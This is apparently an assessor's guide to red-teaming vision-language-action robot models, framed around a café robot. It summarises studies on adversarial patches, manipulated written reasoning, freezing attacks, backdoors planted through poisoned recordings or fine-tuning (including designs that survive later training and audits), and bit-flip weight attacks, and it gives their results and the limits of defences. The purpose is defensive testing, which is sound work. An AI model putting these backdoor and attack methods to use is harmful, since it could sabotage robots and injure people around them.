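Some VLA models write out their reasoning before they output movements. DeepThinkVLA, which has 2.9 billion parameters, writes a few sentences that name the objects in the scene and the next step, then outputs ten movements and starts again. The sentences might guide the arm, or they might only describe movements that the image and the instruction have already determined.

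Trinh, Azam and colleagues tested this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) by swapping the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated trials per condition on LIBERO's ten Goal tasks and counted how often the robot completed the original task.

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success on the original task |
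|---|---|---|
| Original | Based on the original instruction | 97.3% |
| Original | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Based on the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Based on the original instruction | 59.3% |

With the instruction swapped, correct reasoning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 59.3%. All ten tasks improved, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 31.7 to 63.8 percentage points. Both cases used the same false instruction and starting positions, so the reasoning must influence the arm.

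The written reasoning has only partial influence. Before the test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. The false instruction may still have affected the movements directly, or the model may have performed worse because the instruction and the reasoning disagreed.

An attacker would more likely leave the instruction alone and change only the reasoning, which lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. Trinh and colleagues watched recordings of five attempts to turn on the stove. The robot succeeded in the three where the altered reasoning named an object that wasn't in the scene. It failed in the other two, where the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for that instead. Most of the possible replacement names referred to objects that weren't in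 the scene, so an attacker who chose a visible object might lower the success rate by more than 20.8 points.

Part of the 20.8 points could also come from how the team replaced the reasoning. Its software fed text back into the model with duplicate formatting markers. In a single check, feeding the model's own unaltered reasoning back this way changed the next movement by up to about a quarter of that movement's largest position value. Nobody has measured the effect on success, which would require whole trials with the unaltered reasoning fed back in as a control.

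Before the main experiment, the team swapped object names in the reasoning for all four groups of LIBERO tasks. The success rate fell by 19.3 points on the Goal tasks and by 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others. Testing only the Object tasks could therefore have suggested that the reasoning hardly matters.

To edit the reasoning, an attacker has to control part of the software that runs the model. The café's server administrator has that access, but could alter the movement commands just as easily. The reasoning becomes a more important entry point if the system lets other people correct it or sends it through a separate service before the robot moves.

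### A tablecloth that changes the plan

Huang and colleagues developed TRAP, an attack that uses a printed patch to make the model reason as if the user had asked for a different object, without changing the software. They optimised the patch on three models with white-box access. Of the three, only InstructVLA reasons in ordinary sentences. MolmoAct predicts a depth map and a path across the image, and GraspVLA outputs a box around the target and a position for the grasp.

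In the first test, each model received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. GraspVLA did the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the task in the instruction. In MolmoAct and InstructVLA, the reasoning and the instruction had roughly equal influence.

The next table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task in simulation, so higher numbers mean more damage. This is stricter than a failure rate. *AttackVLA* (2025) found that earlier attacks mostly made robots fail or freeze, which would score zero here.

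| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Optimised for movements only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised for reasoning only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% |
| Optimised for both | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% |

On MolmoAct and GraspVLA, a patch optimised to change the model's reasoning worked far better than one optimised to change its movements. On InstructVLA, the reasoning-only patch could make the model write the attacker's plan, but the arm often repeated the same movements. The robot completed the attacker's task about as rarely as it did with random noise. Counting altered sentences would therefore overstate how often the robot carried out the attacker's plan.

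A similar gap appeared on a real robot running GraspVLA. The user asked for a carrot, and the patch was meant to make the arm pick up a knife. The reasoning changed at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 5. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate runs from about 15% to 58%. When the patch was a tablecloth with objects on top, the attack succeeded in 19 of 50 trials, and in 17 of 50 with a less conspicuous pattern.

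The attack was weaker on a different version of the same model. A patch made for one version of MolmoAct succeeded 48% of the time on that version and 18% on another. For InstructVLA, the rate fell from 33% to 9%. On a task where the attack had worked especially well, paraphrasing the user's instruction lowered its success rate against InstructVLA from 67% to 25%, but hardly changed the rate against MolmoAct.

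A patch optimised only to change the reasoning may also affect the arm directly, because the action stage uses information from the image too. To check, a tester can leave the patch in view and replace the altered reasoning with reasoning from a clean image. If the arm reaches for the carrot again, the attack worked mainly through the reasoning.

### Plan the language trials

Each hostile text in the café's test needs a harmless counterpart that changes about as much.

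| Route | Hostile version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | An edited order that still asks for the mug in the basket | A paraphrase with about as many changed words |
| Writing in the scene | A card that says to use the bin | A card of the same size with the opening hours |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning that names the bowl | The model's own reasoning, fed back unchanged |

The café's version of π0 doesn't output written reasoning, so the last row applies only if a later model does. For the instruction trials, someone who hasn't seen the results should confirm that each edited order still describes the same task.

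Suppose the robot completes 95 of 100 trials with the original order, 80 with a paraphrase and 72 with a hostile edit. The success rate with the hostile edit is 23 percentage points lower than with the original order, but only 8 points lower than with the paraphrase, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 trials each. The café would have good evidence that its robot handles unfamiliar phrasing badly, but little evidence that the hostile edit does more harm than a paraphrase.

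In each trial, the tester should note which object the gripper approached, whether it picked the object up and where it put it. If the system produces text, the tester should record and report it separately, because a plan to put the mug in the bin doesn't show that the robot did so.

The report also has to name the kind of system tested. In some robots, a language model only chooses from fixed skills, such as "grasp the mug", and conventional software carries them out. If a jailbreak makes that model choose a dangerous skill, the tester has found a weakness in the planner. The result is weak evidence about a VLA model, which may carry out the same dangerous request without a jailbreak or may be unable to perform the movement.

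## Test the action stage

Nothing in the model checks the movement commands that the action stage outputs. The later stages may still produce a grasp that works if the vision stage estimates the mug's position slightly too far left, but if the action stage outputs a movement 5 cm too far left, the arm makes that movement unless the robot's controller prevents it. The model can respond only after the camera has recorded the result, when the mug may already have fallen.

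Most attackers who target the action stage reach it indirectly, through the camera image or the model's weights. Their attacks belong in this section because the attackers optimise them to change how the robot moves.

### How an error shows in the output

OpenVLA divides the stored range for each axis into bins and gives every bin a probability. An error moves the action to another bin, still within that range. The attacker's obvious objective is therefore to raise the probability of a wrong bin.

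A regression model such as OFT has no bins and usually no built-in limit, so an error can be a shift of any size.

Flow matching is harder to predict, because π0 refines its movements over ten steps and each step depends on the draft so far. In the earlier example, an attack that added 0.2 to the predicted direction at a single step shifted the result by 0.02. That assumed the other nine steps stayed the same. In a real model they respond to the altered draft:

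`final error = 0.02 × (1 + 0.1 × g)^9`

Here `g` is how much the predicted direction changes when the draft is off by 1. If `g` is −1, the later steps shrink the error to 0.008. If `g` is 2, they increase it to 0.10, five times its original size.

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) looked for this growth in π0. They showed the model an altered image at one early step and the clean image at all the others. The disturbance in the predicted direction faded at first, then grew roughly threefold.

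Token attacks such as TMA need a new objective for π0 because it has no action bins, and an obvious replacement may work badly. Tae and Lee rewrote UADA to push π0's finished action chunk as far as possible from the normal one. The attack made π0 fail only 13.2% of the tasks it could otherwise do, compared with 3.7% for a random patch.

On π0.5, the rewritten UADA broke 30.5% of tasks on average, but its three repeats varied widely. The average understates the risk, because an attacker needs only one patch that works. On the Spatial tasks, the published average and spread are consistent with one patch that broke every task and two that broke almost none.

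### A robot that stops responding

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered camera images so that the model would output no movement, whatever the user asked for. The attack requires the model's weights but not the user's instruction. It also requires access to the camera feed, because it changes pixels across the whole image, by at most 4 levels out of 255.

The altered images froze OpenVLA 95.4% of the time, SpatialVLA (another token-based model) 73.3% and π0 59.8%. Random noise froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time and never froze the other two.

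These percentages count single images, not trials, so they don't measure how long a robot would stand still. OpenVLA was designed to use about five images a second. If each image had an independent 95% chance of freezing the robot, a freeze would last 20 images on average, or four seconds. It could last much longer, because a still arm leaves the camera view almost unchanged. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that this makes freezing more stable than attacks that move the arm, which change the view and can undo their own effect.

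The 59.8% figure for π0 is weak evidence that someone could freeze the café's robot. The attack works by making the model output a token that ends its action sequence, but π0's flow-matching stage has no such token and always produces a full chunk of actions. The team may have tested a token-based version of π0 or the output of its language model. The evaluation also used only simulation benchmarks.

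A robot that freezes can still be unsafe. The kitchen robot might stop with a full mug held over the edge of the counter, and staff could think it has finished or is waiting for an order.

### DRIFT: a patch on the gripper

Tae and Lee designed DRIFT for flow-matching models. Their patch disturbs the direction π0 predicts at the start of its refinement, when the draft is still mostly noise. The patch stays in view throughout, so it can affect all ten refinement steps.

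The attacker needs the model's weights beforehand, then only a moment to stick the patch on the gripper. In the café, the attacker would have to be a staff member or a technician. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the patch stays in the same part of the picture, which helps the attacker.

The patch covered about 2% of the wrist camera's image for π0 and about 8% for π0.5. It made π0 fail 99.8% of the tasks it normally completed, and π0.5 fail 99.3%. Random patches of the same sizes made them fail 3.7% and 6.5%, respectively. The team optimised the patches on the Spatial tasks and reused them on the other three groups.

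EDPA and UPA-RFAS did much less damage to π0 than to OpenVLA. Given DRIFT's results, this seems more likely to be because those attacks were badly suited to π0 than because flow matching protects a robot. Correct joint readings don't protect π0 either, since Tae and Lee's attack worked without changing them.

DRIFT's average movement error on π0 was small, with an NAD of 8.5% compared with 3.6% for a random patch. Judging by the recordings, this was enough to make the robot fail because the gripper closed too early. In the clean trials, the gripper closed around the 46th movement. In five patched trials, it closed within the first seven. The arm then travelled about 40 cm with the gripper shut, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm.

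NAD can understate this kind of failure because it averages the error over all the movement values. If the gripper's opening had the largest possible error and the other six values had none, the NAD would be only 14%. An assessor should ask for the error in each value separately.

All the tests were simulated. Tae and Lee describe the patch as a sticker 2 to 3 cm wide, but they pasted it into the image digitally and report no printed version. The patches also transferred poorly between models. Those made for π0 broke at most 8.9% of π0.5's tasks, and those made for π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's. The café's private copy is closer to the public π0 than π0.5 is, so these figures don't show how well a patch would transfer to it.

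A test with one weak patch can also make a model look safer than it is. When Tae and Lee limited how far the patch could differ from plain grey, it broke at most 8.2% of tasks at one limit and 97% at twice that limit.

DRIFT may act through more than the action stage. In one task, the share of attention from the word "bowl" to the part of the image containing the patch rose from 1.7% to around 30%. DRIFT therefore disturbed the language-mapping stage too, so a failure under DRIFT doesn't prove that the action stage is the weak part.

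### FlowHijack: planted errors that look like clumsiness

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in π0 that also acts early in the refinement. The attacker has to control the model's fine-tuning, as the café's contractor does, or persuade someone to download a corrupted copy. The triggers are ordinary sights, such as an upside-down cup or a plant in the background.

One of the two planted behaviours, pose-locking, sends the arm to a fixed position. The other adds a small, constant offset to every movement, so the gripper closes just beside the object.

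With the upside-down cup in view, the robot failed every Goal task under either behaviour. Without the cup, the offset version completed 97.8% of them, slightly more than the untampered model's 95.8%. On the Long tasks, the robot failed 58% to 64% of the time with the cup in view and about 18% without it. The backdoor was specific to the cup's orientation, since an upright cup or one on its side caused failures only around 10% of the time.

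The offset is the more worrying behaviour for an assessor, because it resembles poor calibration. An and colleagues tried rejecting any movement that ended more than 10 cm from the target. This cut the failure rate from 100% to 17.8% under pose-locking, but only to 82.2% under the offset. A real robot might not be able to run this check, because it requires a reliable position for the target.

Speed may not expose the backdoor either. An early version made the arm's speed fluctuate wildly, but the final version closely followed the normal speed in the one task they plotted. (The plotted speeds can't be right as labelled. They put normal movement at 6 to 7 metres a second, far too fast for a tabletop arm, so only the comparison is useful.)

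Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor without removing it. After 10,000 steps, pose-locking still caused failures in 67.7% of triggered Goal trials. An and colleagues also describe two cases in which the gripper on a real Franka arm closed without grasping anything, but they give no success rates.

### DURA: steering with an ordinary-looking picture

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes DURA, an attack that uses an image generator to make a patch that looks like a normal picture. The patch is meant to steer the robot towards a movement the attacker chose, such as staying still. The attacker can optimise the patch using either the model's weights or only the movements the model returns. A customer of a hosted service that returns movements for submitted images would have enough access to use the second method.

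On OpenVLA, the patch caused an average failure rate of 100% when the attacker had the model's weights and 86.0% when the attacker didn't. The harmless picture the patch was made from is an essential control, because it alone raised the failure rate to 39.5%, from 23.5% with no picture. Without the weights, the failure rate was 73 percentage points higher with the patch than with the harmless picture on the Spatial tasks, but only 13 points higher on the Long tasks.

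As with TMA, the failure rates don't show whether the robot made the chosen movement or failed in some other way.

The results table lists FreezeVLA's 95.4% beside DURA's failure rates, but that figure measures frozen images, not failed trials. The "Physical" columns appear to contain simulated trials, as in the study by Wang, Han and colleagues, though Han and colleagues did separately print the patch and use it on a Franka arm with one fixed camera.

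DURA's other target was π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. DURA's results are therefore evidence about token models and don't apply to the café's flow-matching version.

| Attack | Access needed | Model | Effect | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreezeVLA | Weights and the camera feed | OpenVLA | 95.4% of images produce no movement | 8.3% with random noise |
| DRIFT | Weights, then the gripper | π0 | Breaks 99.8% of tasks it normally completes | 3.7% with a random patch |
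| FlowHijack, offset version | Control of fine-tuning | π0 | 64% to 100% of trials fail with the cup in view | 1% to 17% fail with no trigger |
| DURA | Movements the model returns, then a place in view | OpenVLA | 86.0% of trials fail | 39.5% with a harmless picture |

DRIFT and DURA both use "trajectory" to mean the steps inside a generator, not the path of the arm. In DRIFT these steps are π0's drafts, and in DURA they are the image generator's.

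### How long the arm moves without a new image

π0's action chunks leave a gap between images of 0.5 seconds on its faster arms (25 movements at 50 a second) and 0.8 seconds on its slower ones. If the gripper moves at 25 cm a second, it covers 12.5 cm in the shorter gap and 20 cm in the longer one.

The robot's reaction time is longer than the gap. Suppose the arm waits while the model computes each prediction, which takes about 0.07 seconds, and a customer reaches for the mug just after the camera takes a picture. The faster arm waits for that prediction and makes all 25 movements before the camera takes a new picture and the model computes again. The arm's first movement that accounts for the hand comes about 0.65 seconds after the customer reached out.

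Vishwanathan and colleagues say that safe manipulation in changing surroundings needs a control rate of at least 10 to 20 times a second. π0 uses only two new images a second, but a supplier could say that it easily meets this requirement because it makes 50 movements a second. The assessor should ask for both the movement rate and the image rate.

Using new images more often helps when something in the scene moves, but the benefit against an attack depends on how long the attack stays in view. Suppose someone shines a pattern at the camera for 0.1 seconds. If π0 uses an image every 0.5 seconds, there is a 20% chance that the pattern appears in one, in which case it affects 25 movements. If π0 uses an image every 0.1 seconds, the pattern is certain to appear in one but affects only 5 movements. The expected number of affected movements is 5 either way. The shorter gap prevents the worst case,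 half a second of corrupted movement, but makes small disturbances more common.

Taking new images does nothing against a patch that stays in view, because each new image contains the patch. In Tae and Lee's tests, π0 used a new image after every five movements and still failed almost every time.

Predicting more often has drawbacks. Each prediction takes 0.07 seconds, so the computer can process a new image about every four movements. That would shorten the gap to 0.08 seconds but require six times as many predictions. The arm may also move less smoothly. Li and colleagues note that chunks make movement more consistent over time. π0 starts each chunk from new random numbers, so one chunk may approach the mug from the left and the next from the right. More frequent predictions create more opportunities for such a switch.

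When Vishwanathan and colleagues ran MolmoAct-7B on computers built for robots, about 75% of the delay came from generating tokens one at a time, including the written reasoning. A newer computer with five times the processing power was only 1.4 times as fast, because reading from memory was the bottleneck.

A tester can run the same tasks with a new image every 25, 12 or 6 movements, and record the success rate and how smooth the path is at each setting. The best setting for the café is probably the shortest gap between images at which neither gets noticeably worse.

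### Feed the model a false joint reading

π0 uses the robot's joint angles to work out where its arm is. Suppose the shoulder reading is wrong by 2 degrees and the gripper is 60 cm from that joint. The reading then puts the gripper about 2 cm from its true position, enough to miss the mug's handle.

The cameras would still show the arm's true position. π0 might follow either the images or the false joint reading, depending on its training, and only a test can show which. A robot that mostly ignores its joint readings would resist this attack but would be more vulnerable to patches that imitate an arm.

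The effect of a false reading depends on where the attacker changes it. If the attacker alters only the message to the model, the robot's controller still has the correct angle and can enforce its limits. If the attacker tampers with a sensor that the controller also uses, the controller may let the arm leave its permitted space because the false reading places the arm inside it.

There is little published evidence, as the survey's attack records showed. For robot state, Liu and colleagues found more defences than direct attacks, but no agreed description of what the attacker can do. The defences may therefore protect against threats that nobody has properly measured.

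The simplest test can be done without moving a robot. The tester gives the model the same image and instruction twice, once with the true sensor reading and once with a false one, and compares the two action chunks. For π0, the random starting numbers must be the same both times, because changing them also changes the chunk. If the chunks differ by more than a centimetre or so, the tester should then run simulated trials with readings that are offset, delayed or stuck at one value. Trials with offsets no larger than the sensor's normal error can serve as the control.

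### Measure what the arm did

Suppose two patches each make the robot fail 40 of 50 trials. With the first, the arm stops above the counter in every failed trial, while with the second, it hits the counter in 12 trials. The robot's success rate is 20% with either patch, but the second is more dangerous.

**Path deviation.** Yang and colleagues compared the gripper's path with and without their patterned ball:

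`deviation = (1/T) × Σ |p_t − q_t| / |p_T − p_0|`

`p_t` is the gripper's position at step `t` of the clean trial, `q_t` is its position with the ball present, and `T` is the number of steps. If the clean path ends 40 cm from its start and `q_t` is 10 cm from `p_t` on average, the deviation is 25%.

The paper describes the denominator as the total path length, but the formula uses the straight-line distance from start to end. If the robot wiped the counter and finished 5 cm from where it began, the same 10 cm error would give 200%. Errors reported in centimetres are easier to compare between tasks.

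Timing can distort the measure too. A robot moving at 20 cm a second that follows the correct path half a second late will be about 10 cm off at every step, even though it never leaves the path. So the tester should also record the distance to the nearest point on the clean path. Because π0 never moves exactly the same way twice, the tester needs two clean trials to see how much deviation is normal.

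The direction of the error also helps identify its cause. A robot whose gripper misses by 3 cm, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, is probably just imprecise. If the gripper always misses to the left, something is biasing it, such as a calibration fault or FlowHijack's offset.

The tester should record the peak contact force, how long the contact lasted and what the arm touched. Trials without an attack are essential for comparison, because every grasp involves contact and SABER's robots averaged hundreds of violations per trial even when they weren't attacked. In simulation, collision counts are more trustworthy than forces, which depend on the stiffness set for the objects.

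**Time frozen** is how long the arm stands still while the task is unfinished. Only pauses longer than the normal ones in clean trials should count.

**Workspace breaches.** The tester should separately count the movements outside the permitted space that the model commanded and those that the arm made. If the controller blocked 30 such commands, it protected the café, but the model is still vulnerable and depends on the controller to block them.

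### What an ordinary motion controller would stop

A typical controller can limit joint angles, speed and the space the arm may enter. It has no information about the task, so it can't distinguish the right mug from the wrong one.

| Error | Would the controller stop it? |
|---|---|
| A movement beyond a joint's range or outside the workspace | Yes, if someone has set the limits correctly |
| A sudden jump or violent shaking | Usually, by limiting speed and acceleration |
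| Pressing against the counter or a person | Only if the arm can detect force or collisions |
| Closing the gripper too early, as under DRIFT | No |
| Missing by a few centimetres, as with FlowHijack's offset | No |
| Standing still | No, unless a separate timer raises an alarm |
| Moving smoothly to the wrong object | No |

A technician can check the limits by sending out-of-range commands directly to the controller, at low speed and with nobody near the arm. Because this test bypasses the model, the result holds whichever attack produces the command.

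The technician should also check what the robot does after the controller stops it. An arm that goes limp or opens its gripper could drop a hot drink. An attacker who can trigger the stop repeatedly can also keep the robot out of service without breaching a limit.

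## Check training data and weights for planted behaviour

Tests that change a trained model's inputs find a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger. In the earlier example where a blue cup is the trigger, the robot could perform as well as any other robot in 500 trials without the cup.

Attackers train for this result. They usually reduce two errors at once:

`loss = error on normal recordings + λ × error on poisoned recordings`

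In the poisoned recordings, the trigger is present and the attacker's chosen movement counts as correct. `λ` sets the weight of these recordings in training. The first part is ordinary training, so the attacker also improves the score the buyer will later check.

Comparing clean success rates rarely helps either. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in OpenVLA. When the trigger was absent, the backdoored model had a 95.6% success rate on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, compared with 96.9% for a normal model. Confirming such a small gap would take about 3,300 trials with each model, and ordinary differences between training runs could also cause a gap of that size.

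### Where an attacker can plant it

The café's map has one row for training data, weights and add-on files, but each gives an attacker a different degree of control.

Someone who contributes to a public dataset controls only their own recordings, but a small share of poisoned recordings can be enough to plant a behaviour. In the main tests in *AttackVLA*, poisoned recordings made up 4% of the training set, which would be 20 in a set of 500. Li and colleagues point out that robot demonstrations come from varied and possibly unvetted sources, and that 21 institutions supplied Open X-Embodiment.

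The café's contractor has more control, because a fine-tuning service chooses the training objective as well as the data. It may be able to plant behaviour without leaving a poisoned recording to find. AttackVLA planted its backdoor through a LoRA add-on, and the attack worked better with larger add-ons.

Whoever publishes a base model controls every weight in it. Without that access, an attacker who can disturb the memory of the computer running the model can still change the weights after they have passed inspection.

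### Triggers in the camera image

*BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that a fine-tuning service could plant in two steps. The attacker first retrains the vision stage so that its features for ordinary images stay close to the original model's, while images with the trigger produce very different features. The attacker then freezes the vision stage and trains the rest of the model on clean recordings only. The later stages are not trained on the trigger's features, so the arm drifts off course when the trigger appears.

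The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. When one was in view, OpenVLA completed at most 5% of the simulated tasks in any group. Without them, its success rate was at most 5 percentage points below normal. The attacker can make the robot fail this way but doesn't choose what it does instead.

*BadVLA* also reports that simply mixing poisoned recordings into the training data cut the model's success rate to zero, even without the trigger. Later studies used poisoned recordings successfully, so this result doesn't show that they can't work.

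### Triggers that combine an image with words

DropVLA makes the gripper open when its trigger appears, so the robot drops whatever it is carrying. AttackVLA tested this attack under the name TabVLA. The poisoned recordings contained a red dot in the image, an ordinary adverb in the instruction, or both. A customer might use that adverb without knowing it is a trigger.

The team's own method, BackdoorVLA, makes the robot carry out a different task from start to finish. In each poisoned recording, the team added an object to the scene and a set phrase to the instruction, then replaced the movements with those of another task. In the café, the robot might smoothly put the mug in the bin after the customer asked it to put the mug in the basket.

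The team also trained separate models for each kind of trigger. On average, the robot did the attacker's task in 66.7% of simulated trials with the phrase alone, 46.2% with the object alone and 58.4% with both. On the Goal tasks, OpenVLA did the attacker's task in 100% of trials with the phrase but only 5.3% with the object. Those tasks share one scene, so the model may have learned to rely on the words.

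### Joint positions and drift inside a chunk

In State Backdoor, the joint-position attack in the survey by Liu and colleagues, the attacker poisons the training data. A tester who starts every trial with the arm in the same position could miss the trigger, even if they try many objects and phrases.

SilentDrift hides the planted behaviour in the action chunk. Liu and colleagues list it among attacks that exploit action chunks and the build-up of small errors. Suppose each of 25 movements in a chunk starts where the last one ended and goes 1 mm too far left. The gripper is then 2.5 cm off target before the model uses a new image, although no single movement looks wrong.

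### AttackVLA's comparison

AttackVLA tested nine attack methods on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST. The table shows average attack success rates over LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The rates measure three different outcomes, so only rows with the same outcome are comparable. RoboGCG is the instruction attack by Jones and colleagues.

| Attack | Attacker acts during | Outcome counted | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
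|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | Use | Task fails | 100.0% | 39.5% | Not run |
| UPA | Use | Task fails | 94.2% | 43.6% | Not run |
| TMA | Use | Task fails | 100.0% | 54.7% | 24.8% |
| PGD | Use | Robot stays static | 17.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| RoboGCG | Use | Robot stays static | 79.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| FreezeVLA | Use | Robot stays static | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| BadVLA, pixel patch | Training | Task fails | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
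| BadVLA, red mug | Training | Task fails | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| DropVLA, image | Training | Robot stays static | 97.0% | 73.8% | 94.0% |
| DropVLA, words | Training | Robot stays static | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| DropVLA, both | Training | Robot stays static | 95.0% | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| BackdoorVLA, both | Training | Robot does the attacker's task | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

The paper's introduction gives BackdoorVLA's rates as about 76%, 52% and 43%. For π0-FAST, one results table gives 48.2% and another gives 43.2%, because the tables have different rates for the Object tasks (56.7% and 43.3%) and the Goal tasks (10.0% and 3.3%). The overall average of 58.4% uses the 48.2% figure.

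π0-FAST resisted most of the attacks made during use, but BadVLA and DropVLA worked on it almost every time. If a supplier shows that a model withstands patches, that is no evidence that nobody tampered with its training.

Ordinary failures inflate some of these rates. With BackdoorVLA planted, SpatialVLA completed only 19% of the Long tasks when no trigger was present. BadVLA's 100% failure rate on the same tasks may therefore have little to do with its trigger, a problem AttackVLA acknowledges. BackdoorVLA's rate is less affected because it measures whether the robot completes the attacker's task, which an unreliable robot is unlikely to do by accident.

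The team also tested three attacks on a real Franka arm with π0-FAST, over 200 trials. BackdoorVLA made the robot do the attacker's task in 50% of trials with the trigger, and the robot did its normal task in 60% of trials without it. DropVLA succeeded in 20% of trials. The robot failed in 42.5% of trials with TMA's printed patch, but the backdoored robots also failed in 40% of trials without a trigger, so ordinary failures could explain most of TMA's result.

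Filtering the inputs did little to stop BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA in simulation. The attack's success rate was 75.6% with noise added to the images and 54.7% with a language model screening the instructions. Adding a protective sentence before every instruction stopped the attack completely but also stopped the robot from doing its normal tasks.

### Does later fine-tuning remove it?

A buyer might hope that fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean recordings will overwrite anything planted in it. The studies measure this with a combined score:

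`attack success = share of success lost with the trigger × share of success kept without it`

If the trigger cuts the success rate from 90% to 9%, and the robot keeps 95% of its normal success without the trigger, the score is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%.

*BadVLA* reports scores of 71% to 100% after further training on new groups of tasks. But when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model containing BadVLA's backdoor on clean recordings, the average score on OpenVLA was only 31.7%. The results may differ because BadVLA plants its behaviour in the vision stage, so its survival may depend on how much the user retrains that stage.

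Zhou and colleagues designed their own backdoor, INFUSE, to survive the user's fine-tuning. They assume the attacker controls the base model before release but has no access to the user's recordings or training. They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The vision encoder, projector and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the small network that processes joint readings. They then planted the behaviour only in the parts that barely changed, using objects such as a blue mug as the trigger.

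| Model and test, after clean fine-tuning | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OFT, real Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

Where a backdoor was planted in OpenVLA affected its score after fine-tuning. A backdoor planted throughout the model scored 42.2%, while one planted only in the parts that change most scored 10.8%.

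The 79.8% on the real arm sounds more dramatic than the underlying success rates. The backdoored robot completed 28.3% of its tasks without the trigger and 5.3% with it. A robot without the backdoor completed only 29.3%, so most trials would have failed anyway.

On π0.5, INFUSE left clean success rates 3 to 9 percentage points below a normal model's. A buyer with a trusted copy might notice the drop, but would still need to rule out ordinary differences in training.

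### Weights changed in memory

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose weights are stored as 8-bit whole numbers, from −128 to 127, and multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 0.01, a stored 5 gives a weight of 0.05. Flipping the bit that sets the sign turns the 5 into −123 and the weight into −1.23.

An attacker might flip bits with Rowhammer, which accesses one part of memory so often that neighbouring cells change. Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker can run a program on a computer that shares the model's memory, knows the weights, and faces no effective error correction.

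The researchers chose which bits to flip by estimating how far each flip would push the robot's movements in one direction. In simulation, three chosen flips cut OpenVLA's success rate on the Spatial tasks from 88% to zero over 50 trials, while 300 random flips left it at 80%. π0 took about 100 flips and π0.5 about 300.

They then had π0.5 put a block in a bowl with a real arm. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with its normal weights, 16 of 20 with 100 random flips, and 0 of 20 with 100 chosen flips. A collaborator edited the weights to match what the flips would have produced, without causing any memory faults, so the test shows how such damage affects a robot but not that an attacker could cause it. An earlier attack on graphics memory, cited in the paper, produced 8 flips.

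The random control is also weaker than it looks. Of the 100 chosen flips, 99 were in the action stage's final layer, while the random flips could fall anywhere in the model. Random flips confined to that layer might also have stopped the robot.

These flips make the robot fail all the time, so an ordinary test would reveal them. Gao and colleagues tried to make the failure depend on a trigger, but the success rate without the trigger also fell to zero.

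In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) succeeded in November with 68 bit flips. On OFT, 60 of them make one channel in the projector respond strongly to image patches that show a red mug. The other eight, all in a single weight, turn that response into a large disturbance. With the mug in view, OFT and GR00T N1.7 completed at most 9.9% of the tasks in any LIBERO group. Without it, their success rates fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The researchers ran all the trials in simulation, and flipping 68 specific bits in hardware would be much harder than flipping any eight.

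### What each check would miss

Liu and colleagues recommend checking where the data came from, whether anyone has altered the weights, how the model differs from others, and whether a trigger changes its behaviour, but each of these checks can miss planted behaviour.

| Check | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: records of who supplied the data and files, and how training was done | Unknown sources, and recordings that don't match their instructions | A dishonest supplier, or a changed training objective |
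| Hashes: short fingerprints that change if a file changes | Changes to the file after its publisher computed the hash | Behaviour planted before that, and flips in memory |
| Comparison with the base model | Changes in parts the contractor had no reason to retrain | A backdoor already in the base model, or one hidden among normal changes |
| Trigger search | Backdoors that respond to something the tester tries | Untested objects, phrases, postures and combinations |

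A reviewer can check the recordings by watching a random sample. If 4% are poisoned, a sample of 75 has about a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned recording. In a public pool where 1 recording in 10,000 is poisoned, the sample would have to be about 30,000 for the same chance. BackdoorVLA's recordings would stand out, because the robot does a task that the instruction doesn't ask for, but a reviewer could easily overlook a small offset.

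The café should get the base model's hash from the original publisher, since a contractor who swapped the file could also supply a matching hash. Software has to recheck the weights while the robot runs to catch bit flips in memory. Gao and colleagues estimate that error correction would need about 0.9 GB of extra data for a model with 7 billion parameters. Protecting only the most sensitive 3.1% of a version of OpenVLA kept its success rate at 60% after 100 chosen bit flips. Protecting 14% of π0's action expert failed because the attack could use other bits.

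Comparing the contractor's copy with the base model wouldn't expose INFUSE, because both contain the backdoor in parts that fine-tuning hardly changes. Zhou and colleagues tried an audit that resets suspicious parts of the model, but the attack still scored 90.4% after the audit had reset 20% of them.

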